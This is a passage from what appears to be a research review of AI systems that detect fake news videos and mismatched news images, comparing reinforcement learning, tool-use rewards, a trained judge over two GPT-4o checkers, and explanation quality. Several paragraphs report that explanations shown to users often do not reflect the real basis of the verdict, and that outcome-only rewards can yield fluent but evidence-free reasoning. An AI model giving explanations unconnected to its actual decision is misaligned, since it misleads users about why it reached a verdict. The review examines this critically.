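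Reinforcement learning added fairly little, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 81.2% on FakeVV and from 70.7% to 74.4% on FakeTT, which has only about 300 test videos. The FakeTT gain may not come from reinforcement learning itself, because this stage was also the first to include training videos from FakeTT. Practice at describing videos seems to have mattered more. When the researchers left it out of the reinforcement stage, accuracy on FakeVV fell to 75.5%, lower than with no reinforcement learning. VideoVeritas also benefited from perception exercises.

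Fact-R1 was trained on videos from all three of its test collections, so its scores don't measure how well its training transfers to new collections. Its lead over specialised detectors is also uncertain. On FakeSV, the Fact-R1 paper reports 75.6% for Fact-R1 and 69.5% for FakingRecipe, but a later comparison reports 76.6% for Fact-R1 and 84.6% for FakingRecipe. FakingRecipe may have scored lower in the Fact-R1 paper because it was trained only on FakeVV. The paper says in one place that the specialised detectors were trained this way, but elsewhere that they were trained on all three collections.

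Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FactGuard*, rewarded a similar model for using tools as well. The model can search the web or look more closely at part of a video. Using a tool earns a bonus if the verdict is right and a penalty if it is wrong, whether or not the tool's result affected the verdict. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy on FakeSV fell from 79.3% to 62.0%. But when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on examples of tool use and relied on reinforcement learning alone, the model drifted towards reasoning without tools.

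FactGuard's reward can also set the model's threshold for calling a video fake, because it has separate penalties for false alarms and missed fakes. When the penalty for a miss was twice that for a false alarm, the model caught 83.7% of the fakes in FakeVV. With the penalties reversed, it caught 79.3% and flagged fewer real videos. If half of the test videos are fake, c rose from about 0 to +0.2 while d′ stayed at about 2.0, so the penalties moved the threshold without changing the model's ability to tell fake videos from real ones.

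In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) report better evidence of transfer. They edited one detail in each of 4,406 news photographs, such as a flag, so that the picture no longer matched its caption. Reinforcement learning raised macro-F1 by 4.7 points, to 94.9, on familiar edits and by 4.1 points, to 90.3, on edits that introduced objects absent from the training data. The model had therefore learned more than a list of objects. However, the same image generator made all of these edits, and performance dropped noticeably on pictures from a different generator.

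### A trained judge for two GPT-4o checkers

In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (September 2026), Luo, Li and colleagues left the general model unchanged and trained only a small network to make the final decision. Their system first selects frames around points where the picture or on-screen text changes sharply. One copy of GPT-4o looks for contradictions and signs of editing. Another writes search queries, reads the results and searches again if the results are insufficient. Each gives a written explanation and a probability that the video is fake.

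The small network, called the judge, reads both explanations, the search results, the video's text and the selected frames. It also takes the two probabilities into account. The researchers' published counts show how each part did:

| Part of the system | FakeSV: fakes caught | FakeSV: real accepted | FakeTT: fakes caught | FakeTT: real accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, content only | 50% | 94% | 55% | 64% |
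| GPT-4o, with search | 71% | 60% | 86% | 50% |
| Trained judge | 92% | 77% | 82% | 89% |

The judge separated real from fake much better than either checker. Its overall accuracy was 85.6% on FakeSV and 86.6% on FakeTT, compared with 84.9% and 84.3% for the next-best system. Without search, the judge's accuracy fell by about 6 points on each.

But Luo and colleagues trained the judge separately from the general model partly so that it could learn each collection's peculiarities, such as typical wording. Learning these helps it judge other videos from the same source but could make it less accurate on videos from elsewhere. The researchers tested the system only on FakeSV and FakeTT, both of which supplied training data.

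### Do the explanations give the real reason?

Luo's system presents the two checkers' reasoning as its explanation, but the judge can overrule both. It overruled them on 104 of the 542 videos in FakeSV and 62 of the 299 in FakeTT, about a fifth of each. In those cases, a user would read two arguments that a video is real beside a verdict of "fake", or the reverse. The judge was right in 73% of these cases, so it must have used information that the explanations don't mention. A language model still rated the explanations on FakeTT between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as soundness and persuasiveness. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings don't establish whether an explanation reflects the judge's decision.

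A single model that writes both the explanation and the verdict can have the same problem. In one MMIDR example, a post tells of a woman who helped an old man and was then accused of knocking him down. The search results include a comment that the story is fake. GPT-3.5's explanation cited that comment, but neither student's did. One student's explanation pointed to irrelevant text from a login page, and the other's to a lack of concrete evidence. Both students still correctly labelled the post a rumour.

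Zhang and colleagues show two cases in which Fact-R1 correctly classified a video as fake but cited the wrong detail as evidence. Zeng and colleagues examined 30 of their model's failures and found six in which the model cited something that wasn't in the picture or that nobody had edited. *ThinkDeception* (2026) warns that rewarding only the outcome can produce fluent reasoning unconnected to the evidence. It says Fact-R1's more detailed reward partly reduces this problem.

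Convincing explanations can also make errors more harmful. Qi and colleagues showed ten people 20 mismatched news items with SNIFFER's explanations. People who first thought an item was real changed their minds 87% of the time. All 20 items were fake, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be persuaded as easily that a real item was fake.

### When nobody asks for a check

TRUST-VL's instructions call it a misinformation detection assistant and require every answer to end in "Real" or "Fake". Training on such prompts teaches a model how to respond when someone asks for a verdict, but it may not affect what the model does when a user asks it to summarise a false post or translate its caption. Zhang and Stadie found that general models flagged nearly all fabricated news when asked but seldom questioned it while forecasting share prices.

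Yan and colleagues tested TRUST-VL only by asking it for verdicts. To test whether training also makes a model warn about false content unprompted, researchers could ask for summaries of false posts before and after training and count the warnings. They would also need to include true posts, because a model that warned about everything would be useless. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) provides a related framework for testing whether models notice seven kinds of faulty premise.

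They also didn't test whether the training harmed other abilities, such as reading charts or answering ordinary questions. This is a real risk because the last stage trained the whole model only on fact-checking examples. HAMMER, for example, did worse on its original collection after fine-tuning on MMFakeBench. Qi and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving SNIFFER's language model and image encoder unchanged and training only the part that connects them. Luo's system avoids the risk by leaving GPT-4o unchanged, but this also means GPT-4o is no more likely to check content when someone uses it for anything else.
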